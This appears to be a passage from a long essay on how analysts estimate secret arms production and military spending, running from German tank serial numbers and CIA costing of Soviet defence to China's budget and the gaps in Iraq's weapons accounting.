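N ≈ M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

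Here N is the number of tanks made, M the highest serial number seen and k the number of tanks in the sample. The formula adds one average gap to the highest number because, on average, as many unseen tanks should lie above it as between one captured number and the next. With five captured tanks and a highest number of 60, the estimate is 60 × 1.2 − 1, or 71, with a standard error of about 12. With 20 tanks in the sample, the standard error would be about 5 per cent of the total.

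Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how a central authority gave German tank makers bands of serial numbers that they did not always use up. Different models never shared a block of 100 numbers, so a change of model left the end of a block unused. The analysts used their sample to measure how many numbers were skipped. For the Mark II, an early type, 42 per cent of the sampled numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10 per cent in the last. The analysts reduced their totals accordingly and checked them against the serial numbers of engines.

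Most of their first 1,200 numbers came from captured documents, such as log books and repair records, and not from captured tanks. The following figures are for monthly production:

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional estimate, August 1942 | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were 39 per cent too high in the first month, then 10 and 4 per cent too low. The comparison somewhat favours the serial-number estimates, because the American team in London began this work only in early 1943, after all three months had passed. But their advantage was just as large for tyres. Estimates of German output by other methods ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million tyres a month, while the serial-number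 estimate was 175,500 and the records showed about 186,100.

Conventional analysts had extrapolated from pre-war production figures using British or American experience, or had multiplied the estimated number of German units by their standard equipment. Ruggles and Brodie complain that both methods left analysts so much freedom that they chose whatever result seemed reasonable. Serial numbers give a direct count of output, so estimates based on them need no assumptions about shifts, labour or the use of capacity.

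The same team also made one of the war's most accurate capacity estimates, for Germany's Mark V (Panther) tanks. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted to know how many Panthers they would face, but had only two to examine. The rubber tyres on the tanks' road wheels carried the numbers of the moulds that had shaped them. Among about 20 tyres from one maker, the highest mould number was 77, so the team estimated that the maker had 80 moulds (the formula gives 79.85). British manufacturers told the team how many tyres a mould could produce, and the team subtracted a share for spares. It concluded that Germany could make 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

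Ruggles and Brodie say that the figure of 270 was right only if the tyre makers were working at full capacity. German tyre makers were evidently close to full capacity in early 1944, but Soviet bomber factories in 1956 were under no pressure to do the same.

Counting an input that is not the bottleneck can make an estimate too high, as happened with the V-1 flying bomb. The numbering of finished bombs was too complicated to use, so the analysts counted components such as fuel controls and estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944. Germany probably completed no more than 6,000, because it lacked sheet metal for final assembly while the other parts piled up. The analysts had noticed that their estimate did not fit the rate of launches, but they could not explain why until after the war.

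Estimates from serial numbers also fail when field staff don't collect the numbers. The team underestimated the production of assault guns, which were built on tank chassis, by 71 per cent in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943. Field staff preferred to examine tanks, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". A separate count of the guns fitted to these vehicles gave the right level of production, but the team did not adopt it.

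### Russian shells and missiles since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, outsiders have again been estimating the output of closed arms factories. Some early forecasts assumed that Russia would run out of missiles. According to a count published by Ukraine's defence minister in October 2022, Russia had 609 left of the 1,844 main precision missiles it held before the invasion. Later that year Ukrainian officials suggested that Russia had enough for only a few more mass attacks, but the attacks were still going on three years later.

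Such a forecast is sound only if few new missiles are arriving. A stock of 609 lasts about six months if an army fires 100 a month and makes none, but a year if it makes 50. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined the wreckage of cruise missiles fired at Kyiv in November 2022. Markings showed that one was made that summer and another that autumn, months after Western governments had restricted exports of the electronics they contained. Traders in other countries had kept supplying the parts. Russia also used anti-aircraft missiles and Iranian-designed drones as substitutes against ground targets. By mid-2025 Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that Russia was making 60 to 70 Iskander-M ballistic missiles a month.

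Shell output can be estimated from explosives because the amount needed per shell is fairly stable. A standard 152-millimetre shell holds about 6 to 8 kilograms, so a million shells need 6,000 to 8,000 tonnes, plus propellant. The supply of inputs is harder to establish. Nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of propellant, is also used in paints and varnishes, and a lathe imported from China can cut shell bodies or car parts. Trade records therefore do not show what share of either is diverted to shell production.

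In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, or 3 million a year. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that output reached about 7 million in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021. The Estonian figure includes mortar bombs, tank rounds and rockets, so the two estimates do not necessarily mean that production more than doubled.

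Predictions that Russia would run out of artillery shells were wrong for a different reason from those about missiles. Russia had inherited very large Soviet stocks of shells, which it could fire or refurbish, and from 2023 it received millions more from North Korea. These supplies kept its guns firing while its factories expanded, and an estimate based on explosives and machine tools would not have included them.

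## What military budgets reveal about output

For about 40 years the CIA estimated how much the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces. The Soviet government published a single defence figure each year, which almost no Western analyst believed, so the agency calculated its own total by pricing the troops and weapons it could count. An analyst who knows a secret programme's budget and wants to know what it bought has to do the reverse calculation with the same prices, which were the weakest part of the CIA's estimate.

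### Counting and pricing

The CIA estimated the cost of Soviet defence by *direct costing*, also called the building-block method. Its *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities* describes the method as of December 1976. Analysts listed the physical components of Soviet defence, multiplied the quantity of each by a price, and added up the results in a computer model with 45 accounts. The quality of the counts varied. For construction, they had data on about 95 per cent of missile sites and airfields, but on only 5 to 10 per cent of naval facilities and at most 5 per cent of army ones.

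Analysts usually priced Soviet weapons in dollars first, by estimating the cost of building the same design in an American factory. If they knew the design well, they could do an engineering study. More often they used formulas based on the cost of American weapons, some of which dated from around 1960. For soldiers, they multiplied the number of troops by American rates of pay.

The analysts used Soviet prices for the rouble estimate when they had them. Their price data were best for ships, because they had a large sample of merchant ship prices from Soviet yards. When they had no Soviet prices, they multiplied the dollar cost by a rouble–dollar ratio, often borrowed from a similar industry. The ratio for ammunition, for example, came from tanks and motor vehicles.

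These ratios differed widely between types of equipment. *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) equated 100 million roubles of spending on Moscow's missile defences with $165 million, and 300 million roubles of spending on interceptor aircraft with $720 million. A rouble was therefore worth $1.65 for missile defences and $2.40 for interceptors. An analyst who converted a sum without knowing what it had bought could be wrong by 45 per cent from this cause alone.

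Military research was the only part of the total that the CIA inferred from Soviet financial data. It made up about a fifth of the rouble estimate, and the agency described its research figures as "of the lowest confidence".

### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA sharply raised its estimate of Soviet spending in roubles. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the figures before and after, at 1970 prices:

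| | Estimate a year earlier | Estimate of May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national product | under 8% | 11–13% |

The range for 1970 comes partly from the use of two definitions of defence. According to the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977), spending was 40 to 45 billion roubles on the American definition and 45 to 50 billion on a broader one that the Soviets might have used.

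About 90 per cent of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from new information about prices and costs, and only about 10 per cent from the discovery of larger programmes. If the estimate for 1970 rose from 29 billion to 45 billion roubles, roughly 14.4 billion of the increase came from prices and costs and 1.6 billion from larger programmes. The CIA's estimate of the forces themselves had therefore grown by only 5 or 6 per cent.

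Working in reverse, from spending to forces, would have produced a large overestimate. If a spy had told the CIA in 1975 that the Soviets had spent 45 billion roubles in 1970, analysts using the old prices would have inferred forces 55 per cent larger than those they had counted, and almost none of the extra forces would have existed.

A figure of 50 billion roubles for Soviet defence spending in 1970, which had reached the West through intelligence channels, may have been part of the reason the CIA raised its estimate. Critics suspected that the figure had forced the revision, but the agency replied that its work on prices would have led to the same revision anyway (Harrison 2003, *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*).

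People also disagreed about what the higher figure meant. *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980) reports that "hawkish" critics took it as proof of a drive for military superiority. Les Aspin, a member of Congress, concluded instead that if the same forces cost the Soviets so much more than anyone had thought, they would find it harder to expand them.

### The index-number problem

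The relative size of two countries' armed forces depends on whose prices an analyst uses. Economists call this the *index-number problem*. In a hypothetical case, East has 4 million soldiers and buys 1,000 aircraft a year, while West has 2 million soldiers and buys 2,000 aircraft. A soldier costs $10,000 a year in West and 1,000 roubles in East. An aircraft costs $10 million in West and 5 million roubles in East.

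| | East | West | East ÷ West |
|---|---|---|---|
| At West's prices | $40bn + $10bn = $50bn | $20bn + $20bn = $40bn | 1.25 |
| At East's prices | 4bn + 5bn = 9bn roubles | 2bn + 10bn = 12bn roubles | 0.75 |

East's military effort is a quarter larger than West's when priced in dollars and a quarter smaller when priced in roubles. Countries tend to use more of whatever is cheap at home, so each country's effort looks larger at the other's prices.

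The problem is worse for an analyst who knows only that East spent 9 billion roubles. That converts to $18 billion at the aircraft ratio of $2 to the rouble, or $90 billion at the soldier ratio of $10 to the rouble. The same budget would pay for 9 million soldiers and no aircraft, or 1,800 aircraft and no soldiers.

The CIA's figures show the same effect. Operating costs, including military pay, made up over 65 per cent of its dollar estimate of Soviet defence but only about 40 per cent of its rouble estimate. The CIA's *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975* put Soviet programmes in 1975 at about $114 billion and American ones at $80 billion, so in dollars the Soviet Union seemed well ahead.

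Franklyn Holzman, an American economist, repeatedly criticised the CIA's comparisons for this bias. Becker accepted much of the argument and noted that the CIA did too. The agency's rough calculations in roubles showed a smaller Soviet lead, but it resisted more detailed ones because Soviet factories could not make some American weapons at any realistic price. Becker thought such weapons were probably few. He suggested pricing close substitutes or leaving the weapons out of both countries' totals, and he urged the CIA to publish a study of the problem.

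### Critics who thought the estimates too low

Steven Rosefielde, an economist, and William Lee, a former CIA employee, argued that the CIA was missing growth in Soviet military power, partly because it treated too much of the increase in weapons prices as inflation rather than improved quality. If a factory makes 100 fighters a year and the price rises from 2 million to 3 million roubles, spending rises by half. Real output has also risen by half if the new model is that much better, but not at all if the factory is charging more for the same aircraft.

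Critics also thought the CIA's list of weapons was bound to be incomplete. Becker agreed that some undercounting was likely, but he saw little evidence that it was large and thought pricing errors might offset it. He saw no reason for systematic underpricing unless the CIA's figures for 1970, its base year, were much too low. Very few critics thought those figures were too high. Other economists argued that the full burden of defence should include the losses to civilian industry when the armed forces took the best workers and materials. Becker accepted that these losses mattered for the burden, but considered them separate from direct military spending.

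James Noren and Noel Firth, who wrote a history of the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending, defended those estimates after the Soviet collapse. In Noren's account, confidence in the figures fell after 1976 just as better collection was improving the counts of forces and weapons. The agency had also repriced almost every Soviet weapon.

Noren criticizes the CIA's forecasts, however. Until 1982 the agency kept saying that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. That finding contradicts Rosefielde's view that the CIA was understating growth, but it is not an independent test because it came from the agency's own review.

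A country can keep adding many weapons to its stock after its military spending stops growing. According to the CIA, the Soviets acquired 1,100 intercontinental missiles, 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks between 1976 and 1983, even though their budget was flat.

### What Soviet figures settled

Harrison compares the estimates for 1980 with figures that Soviet officials released later. The other estimates come from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the economist Dmitri Steinberg, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

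| Source | Billion roubles | Share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget on the 1989 definition | 49 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published in 1980 | 17 | 2.8% |

The later figures confirmed that the original defence budget was false. Two former officials, one of whom had run the commission that oversaw Soviet arms production, explained that the government had hidden spending on weapons and military research in the part of the budget for the national economy. The published defence line mainly covered the running costs of the armed forces.

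The true level of Soviet military spending remained unsettled. The CIA's estimate for 1980 is almost twice the corrected Soviet figure, but that figure leaves out items such as investment in arms factories. For 1989, the omitted items came to as much as 15 billion roubles, on top of an official total of 77 billion. After discussing hidden costs with statisticians and former defence managers in Moscow, Steinberg put the total for that year at no more than 133 billion.

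Harrison also analyses a document dated January 1981 that puts Soviet military spending higher than any previous estimate. It appears to be a secret report by a Soviet commission, but it reached the economist Peter Wiles as an unsolicited photocopy in 1991 or 1992, and Harrison cannot be sure it is genuine. Even authentic accounts would record what the state paid, which in a planned economy could differ greatly from the real cost. Conscripts, for example, earned much less than civilian workers because they faced punishment if they left.

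### The budget residual

Analysts can also estimate military spending as a residual in published accounts. Lee started with the total output of Soviet machine builders, subtracted the machinery that went to civilian users, and attributed the rest to weapons. A 1937 document shows that Soviet officials knew the danger of publishing industrial figures from which outsiders could calculate arms purchases this way.

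Errors in the totals carry over into any residual. If machinery output is 100 billion roubles and civilian deliveries are 70 billion, each uncertain by 3 billion, the residual is 30 billion plus or minus about 4 billion. That may be precise enough to show that a large arms industry exists, but it could not reveal a programme costing 300 million roubles, less than a tenth of the error.

Most single programmes were small compared with the uncertainty in total spending. In the 1967 briefing, Moscow's missile defences accounted for 100 million roubles that year, a long-range anti-aircraft missile system for about 200 million, and interceptor aircraft for 300 million. Helms put total spending on defence, nuclear weapons and space in 1968 at "at least" 21 to 23 billion roubles. That range spans 2 billion roubles, more than three times the combined cost of the three programmes.

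The residual also depends on guesses about how the government keeps its accounts. Wiles thought Soviet statisticians subtracted the depreciation of older weapons from arms purchases before recording them. If so, an ordinary reading of the accounts would miss most of the purchases. No evidence has since confirmed the idea.

Becker still recommended that the CIA keep using such methods as a check on direct costing. The two approaches have different sources of error. A wrong rouble–dollar ratio, for example, does not affect a residual calculated entirely in roubles. If the two approaches produced widely different totals, that would be a reason to re-examine both, even though analysts could not tell from the residual or the total which programme was responsible.

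### Three bombs for $1.9 billion

The Manhattan Project shows how much a programme can spend before it produces anything. It had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. By mid-August of that year it had produced three bombs, one for the test in New Mexico and two for the attacks on Japan. That is about $630 million per bomb, but almost none of the money went on making individual weapons. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, cost $74 million.

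An analyst who divided the budget by a plausible price per bomb in early July 1945 would have predicted an arsenal when no weapon had yet been tested. A month later, using the average cost of $630 million per bomb would have led the analyst to underestimate planned output, because the plants were already built and the project's staff expected to make about three bombs a month at far less than that each. Production after the war fell well below those plans, and the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946.

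The project also paid for several methods at once because its leaders did not know which would work. They built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors for plutonium. The largest plant, for gaseous diffusion, was not fully running until August 1945. An analyst who assumed that the government would choose the cheapest method would have expected far more bombs for the money.

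The Manhattan Project would not have stood out in the US national accounts. It was the most expensive secret programme of its time, but it made up less than 1 per cent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War.

### China's defence budget

Current estimates of China's military spending disagree, as the Soviet ones did, because analysts differ over what to count and which prices to use. In March 2025 the Chinese government announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan, or just under $250 billion. The following month, SIPRI estimated that China had spent $314 billion in 2024, including items that the official budget leaves out. The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2024, gave a range of $330 billion to $450 billion for 2024.

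Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, cites an internal American government estimate of Chinese defence spending of about $700 billion, which a senator had made public. China's official budget for 2023 was about $225 billion. Beaver works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and uses the comparison to argue against the view that the United States can safely cut its defence budget. The government has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from hidden programmes and how much from prices.

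The choice of prices can greatly change an estimate of military spending. Beaver reports that Chinese service members earn about a quarter as much as Americans, after adjusting for differences in skill. At American wages, China's 2021 personnel budget rises from $87 billion to $356 billion. The increase of about $270 billion is larger than the whole official budget for 2023, yet the number of soldiers is unchanged. The calculation assumes that the skill adjustment is correct, and it is open to Holzman's objection because it values China's plentiful labour at American prices.

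According to War on the Rocks, the United States spends about ten times as much as Russia on its military at market exchange rates, but only about four times as much after adjusting for what money buys in each country. The adjustment helps compare the resources available to the two armed forces, but it doesn't show how many tanks or missiles either country makes. A conversion based on general consumer prices may also be quite wrong for weapons.

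The Pentagon's estimate of China's annual military spending has a range of $120 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $34 billion in today's dollars, so the uncertainty in one year's estimate is more than the cost of three such projects.

### What a budget can bound

Budget estimates are most useful for ruling out very large programmes. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA used its cost estimates to test forecasts of Soviet forces. In one case, Noren recalls, its economists objected that a joint forecast included unrealistically large numbers of fighters and air-defence missiles. To build them, the Soviets would have had to slow the growth of heavy industry and expand electronics production far more than anyone expected. The argument worked because the forecast programme was large enough to strain the resources of the whole economy.

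A production ceiling calculated from the budget is usually too high to be informative for a small programme in a rich country. The estimated limit on spending can also be too low if money is hidden under civilian headings, as it was in the Soviet Union. Even when the budget figure is correct, the money may not increase output. Soviet ministries sometimes failed to spend their allocations, and extra money could raise prices instead of producing more weapons.

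The CIA recognised that a spending total could not identify individual programmes. Its *Dollar Cost Analysis of Soviet Defense Activities* (1981) compares direct costing with a method that used only rouble totals. Analysts using direct costing counted forces and aircraft first, so they could compare Soviet and American spending by military mission or on particular aircraft. They could not make either comparison from rouble totals alone.

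## Iraq's weapons and the materials it could not account for

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers between 1981 and 1991, and its equipment and staff were worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed its main method of enriching uranium. United Nations (UN) inspectors later used import records to expose a biological weapons programme. Western governments then used what remained unexplained in those records to infer stocks of weapons that did not exist.

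### The missed enrichment route

In September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) estimated that Iraq would need at least four years to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. The JIC, which writes the British government's agreed intelligence assessments, assumed that Iraq would enrich uranium only with centrifuges. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler review, that assumption was wrong. By July 1991 the JIC knew that Iraq had investigated four enrichment methods and had made most progress with *electromagnetic isotope separation*, which the Manhattan Project had used in the 1940s. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter isotope curves more sharply than the heavier one.

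In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, UN inspectors Davis and Kay call the oversight a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Export controls covered centrifuge parts, but any research laboratory could buy the materials for electromagnetic separation. Iraq ordered the iron magnet cores from a European foundry as rough castings and machined them itself, so that the order would not reveal their purpose. Davis and Kay leave open whether the large quantity of these ordinary goods should have raised suspicion.

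A list of bottlenecks covers only the processes an analyst has thought of. A perfect count of Iraq's centrifuge parts would have set a sound upper limit on its centrifuges but revealed nothing about its electromagnetic enrichment of uranium. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, argued in RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991) that the United States had dismissed the electromagnetic method as old and inefficient, while Iraq valued it because it was available and workable. American analysts had made the reverse mistake in 1964, when they dismissed a newer method because they thought the Soviet Union had too much diffusion capacity to bother with centrifuges.

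Experts also underestimated what each machine could do because they used a coefficient based on the method's wartime record. Iraqi engineers had added modern electronic controls to the 1940s design, and Davis and Kay report that these could keep the machines running more than half the time.

Even so, Iraq's output was far below its planned capacity. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had a hall for 70 separators. At their design performance, they could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight were running when American aircraft bombed the site in 1991. One of them had reached about two-thirds of its planned beam current and was available 15 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with a planned 55 per cent. If all eight performed like that one, they could have made roughly 0.3 to 1 kilogram a year.

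Outsiders had seen Tarmiya from above during the war and thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. Its importance became clear after a few rockets hit the largest building and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment away. An engineer who defected in May 1991 then described a huge electromagnetic project, which helped inspectors understand why the site had a 175-megawatt substation. They could learn from the site's electricity supply only once they knew which process to consider.

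The physicist Gsponer (2001) disputes that nobody knew, saying he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use the electromagnetic method. But by his own account he did not write his report on it until 1995 or later, so his conclusion is hard to treat as a forecast.

Inspectors also found that Iraq had imported enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and 6,000 pumps, and enough parts for 10,000 motors. The housings were the bottleneck, so these imports would have allowed at most 2,500 centrifuges. Iraq said it had made little progress with centrifuges. Davis and Kay worried that the machines it surrendered were too crude for the materials it had bought, and that a hidden centrifuge plant might remain, but no such plant was ever found.

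### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing office imported nearly 39 tonnes of it. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq told UNSCOM that all of the growth medium was for hospitals.

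UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (10 April 1995) checked that explanation against hospital demand. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. The 1988 purchase would have lasted them at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

Other details did not fit Iraq's explanation that a clerk had ordered too much by mistake. Hospitals normally receive medium in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils quickly once opened, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals used most. The health ministry also kept buying its usual small quantities, including a few kilograms of two types, even though the purchasing office had imported 2¼ tonnes of those two types only months earlier. UNSCOM had evidence of further purchases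 in large packages in 1989 and 1990, so the mistake would have had to happen repeatedly.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of growth medium still in store, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the 1991 war. It said none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraqi officials produced delivery documents, then admitted they had "recreated" them. UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium to make biological weapons agents and had used part of it to do so.

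Iraq at first refused to discuss the matter, as UNSCOM (1995) reported in June. On 1 July it admitted that it had made biological agents on a large scale, but denied putting them into weapons. In early August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and former head of military industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents and made fuller disclosures. Its first admission came about a month before the defection, according to the chronology in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. In December UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that the disclosures confirmed what it had long believed from its own analysis.

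The inspectors used the import records to identify a specific discrepancy that Iraq could not explain innocently. This added to the pressure Iraq was already under, because it wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions and needed the inspectors' approval.

They were much less useful for estimating how much agent Iraq had made. Assuming that Iraq had used all 39 tonnes would have overstated its consumption by a factor of at least 2.3, because 22 tonnes were still in their drums. Years of inspection established that the programme existed, but its output remained uncertain. Iraq eventually declared 30,000 litres of concentrated agents, but a chapter of a 2004 US Senate committee report, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, quotes an UNSCOM estimate that production of the two main agents could have been two to four times higher than Iraq claimed.

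### From residual to stockpile

Once Iraq admitted growing bacteria for weapons, it could explain most of the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium. In the inspectors' later accounts, about 2.2 tonnes remained unverified, or about 6 per cent of the 1988 import. If the other 15 tonnes or so went into agent production, a 15 per cent error in Iraq's reconstruction of how much it had used would account for the whole remainder.

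Governments drew larger conclusions from it:

| Date | Stage | Figure or claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Import record | nearly 39 tonnes of medium |
| April 1995 | Residual after counting the store | about 17 tonnes |
| By 2003 | Residual after Iraq declared production | about 2.2 tonnes |
| September 1998 | British assessment | Iraq "probably" retains some agent stocks and even weapons |
| May 2002 | British public statement | enough missing medium for over three times the declared anthrax |
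| 2004 | Post-war search | no stocks found |

In 1994 the JIC thought that Iraq had little need for a hidden biological stockpile. By June 1996 it suspected that Iraq was hiding filled weapons, and by September 1998 it considered some retained stocks probable. The Committee of Privy Counsellors asked why the view had changed when there seemed to be no reliable new intelligence. Officials cited Kamal's defection, Iraq's inconsistent figures for production and destruction, its lack of co-operation and the unaccounted-for growth medium. Kamal had said that no stocks of chemical agent remained, and in August 1995 the JIC had agreed that a significant hidden chemical stockpile was unlikely.

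The public claim of May 2002 was about what Iraq could have made. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), part of a later British investigation, shows how easily ministers moved from claims like this to claims about what Iraq had. In April 2002 Tony Blair, then prime minister, told Parliament that "we suspect that the piles of chemical and biological weapons remain".

An analyst who inferred a usable stock in 2003 from the missing medium had to assume that Iraq still had the medium or had turned it into agent without declaring it. Medium bought in 1988 had passed its guarantee date by 1993, and agent made before the 1991 war would have had to survive twelve years in hiding. The estimate of "over three times the declared anthrax" also depended on the assumption that Iraq had used all the missing medium for anthrax. It was therefore an upper limit and was not evidence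 that Iraq had produced anything with the missing medium.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion of March 2003, reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agents in 1991 and 1992. Even with control of the country and access to its scientists, the team could not document that all the biological agents had been destroyed.

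### What else leaves a residual

Iraq's residuals included material that had spoiled, material used in wartime and errors in the original figures, as well as anything deliberately hidden.

Secret destruction was probably the largest cause of the gaps in Iraq's accounting. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq said that Kamal had ordered the destruction of weapons, agents and ingredients in July 1991, without inspectors present. Iraq also said it had destroyed most of the documents. Inspectors later struggled to establish how much Iraq had destroyed, especially when the materials were liquids or powders.

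A country that has secretly destroyed its weapons and a country that has hidden them will therefore leave similar gaps in their accounts. Suppose the chance of a large gap is 90 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so an analyst who began with even odds should raise the probability of a hidden stock only from 50 to 51 per cent.

Iraq's lies made this harder to accept. In 1995 an unexplained quantity and an implausible denial had turned out to be signs of a real programme, and a few years later analysts saw what looked like the same combination. But the evidence was weaker the second time, because secret destruction could explain the gaps that remained. An innocent import could hardly explain the wrong-sized drums and forged paperwork that had come with the 17 tonnes.

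In 2003 inspectors dug up bombs at Al-Aziziyah and found anthrax DNA in two of them. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that a laboratory matched it to the strain Iraq said it had put in such bombs. The match supported Iraq's description of the weapons, but it could not show how many litres of anthrax Iraq had destroyed. In early March Iraq was still preparing a method for verifying the quantities of anthrax and of VX, a nerve agent, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003). The inspectors left on 18 March, and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* recounts that their last months of work had not shortened the list of unresolved issues.

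The accounts for chemical weapons had a similar weakness. According to a table published by the Parliament of Australia, Iraq declared that it had produced 3,859 tonnes of agent, and it put 3,315 tonnes of this into munitions. The table estimates that Iraq fired 80 per cent of the agent in munitions, or 2,652 tonnes, during its war with Iran. If the true share was 70 per cent, about 330 more tonnes would be unaccounted for, and armies' wartime records are not good enough to settle a difference of that size.

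The residuals could also change without any new event in Iraq. In spring 2002 British defence analysts recalculated the quantity of unaccounted-for precursors, the chemicals from which nerve and mustard agents are made. They reduced the total from 4,000 to 3,000 tonnes, and the figure for precursors used only for VX from 610 to 300 tonnes. Officials told the foreign secretary that the numbers were extrapolations from Iraqi declarations and UN data and that precise figures were "inherently difficult". According to the Iraq Inquiry, one official had suggested expressing the chemicals as the number of warheads they could fill, which would have more impact and make the reduction hard for a layman to notice. The foreign secretary insisted on announcing the revision openly. The government maintained that the new figures did not change its view of the threat, although the precursor total was one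 of the main quantities behind that view.

It was legitimate to demand that Iraq explain every gap, because the Security Council had ordered it to declare its weapons and supply evidence that inspectors could verify. An unexplained quantity was therefore a failure to comply, but it did not establish whether the material still existed. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against jumping to the conclusion that unaccounted-for items existed, though he did not exclude the possibility.

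Inspectors did better with objects they could count. Iraq had imported 819 Soviet-designed Scud missiles, and by April 1995 UNSCOM had accounted for them. The JIC had estimated in April 1991 that as many as 600 remained, and in January 1992 that about 100 did. Yet in February 2001 it reported that Iraq might have assembled up to 20 longer-range versions. That number came from a source relaying the words of someone who had reported only once.

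### A stockpile calculated from capacity

In the months before the 1991 war, the JIC estimated that Iraq had 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Analysts had estimated the combined capacity of Iraq's plants at 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and multiplied it by two years of full production. Iraq later declared that it had produced 3,859 tonnes over the entire history of its programme. By Iraq's figures, the stock in 1991 would have been less than 1,100 tonnes even if all the filled munitions left over from the war with Iran had survived. Inspectors could not fully verify these declarations, but the JIC's range was probably at least five times too high.

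The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought the method understandable, given how little evidence analysts had, and noted that the original assessment clearly explained its assumptions. After May 1991 the JIC stopped stating that its figures were worst cases. Readers could then mistake a worst case for a best estimate and conclude that Iraq was hiding the difference between that figure and what it declared. A truthful declaration of 1,100 tonnes would have looked 4,900 to 8,900 tonnes short against an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

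The committee found that the assessments of chemical and biological weapons applied a different "burden of proof" to Iraqi declarations than the nuclear assessments did, considered fewer alternative explanations and leaned towards the worst case. It was more impressed by the nuclear assessments, in which analysts had openly identified earlier mistakes, including the one about enrichment methods. In the United States, the Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major judgements in the government's main pre-war estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed analysts for holding too firmly to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

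### Estimates after the inspectors left

All these estimates drew on far more information than an outsider usually has. Inspectors had opened stores, interviewed scientists and seized documents, and UNMOVIC's database held about a million entries. An analyst with only the supplier's sales ledger would have known of the 39 tonnes of medium, but not of the 22 tonnes still in store or the quantity that hospitals used.

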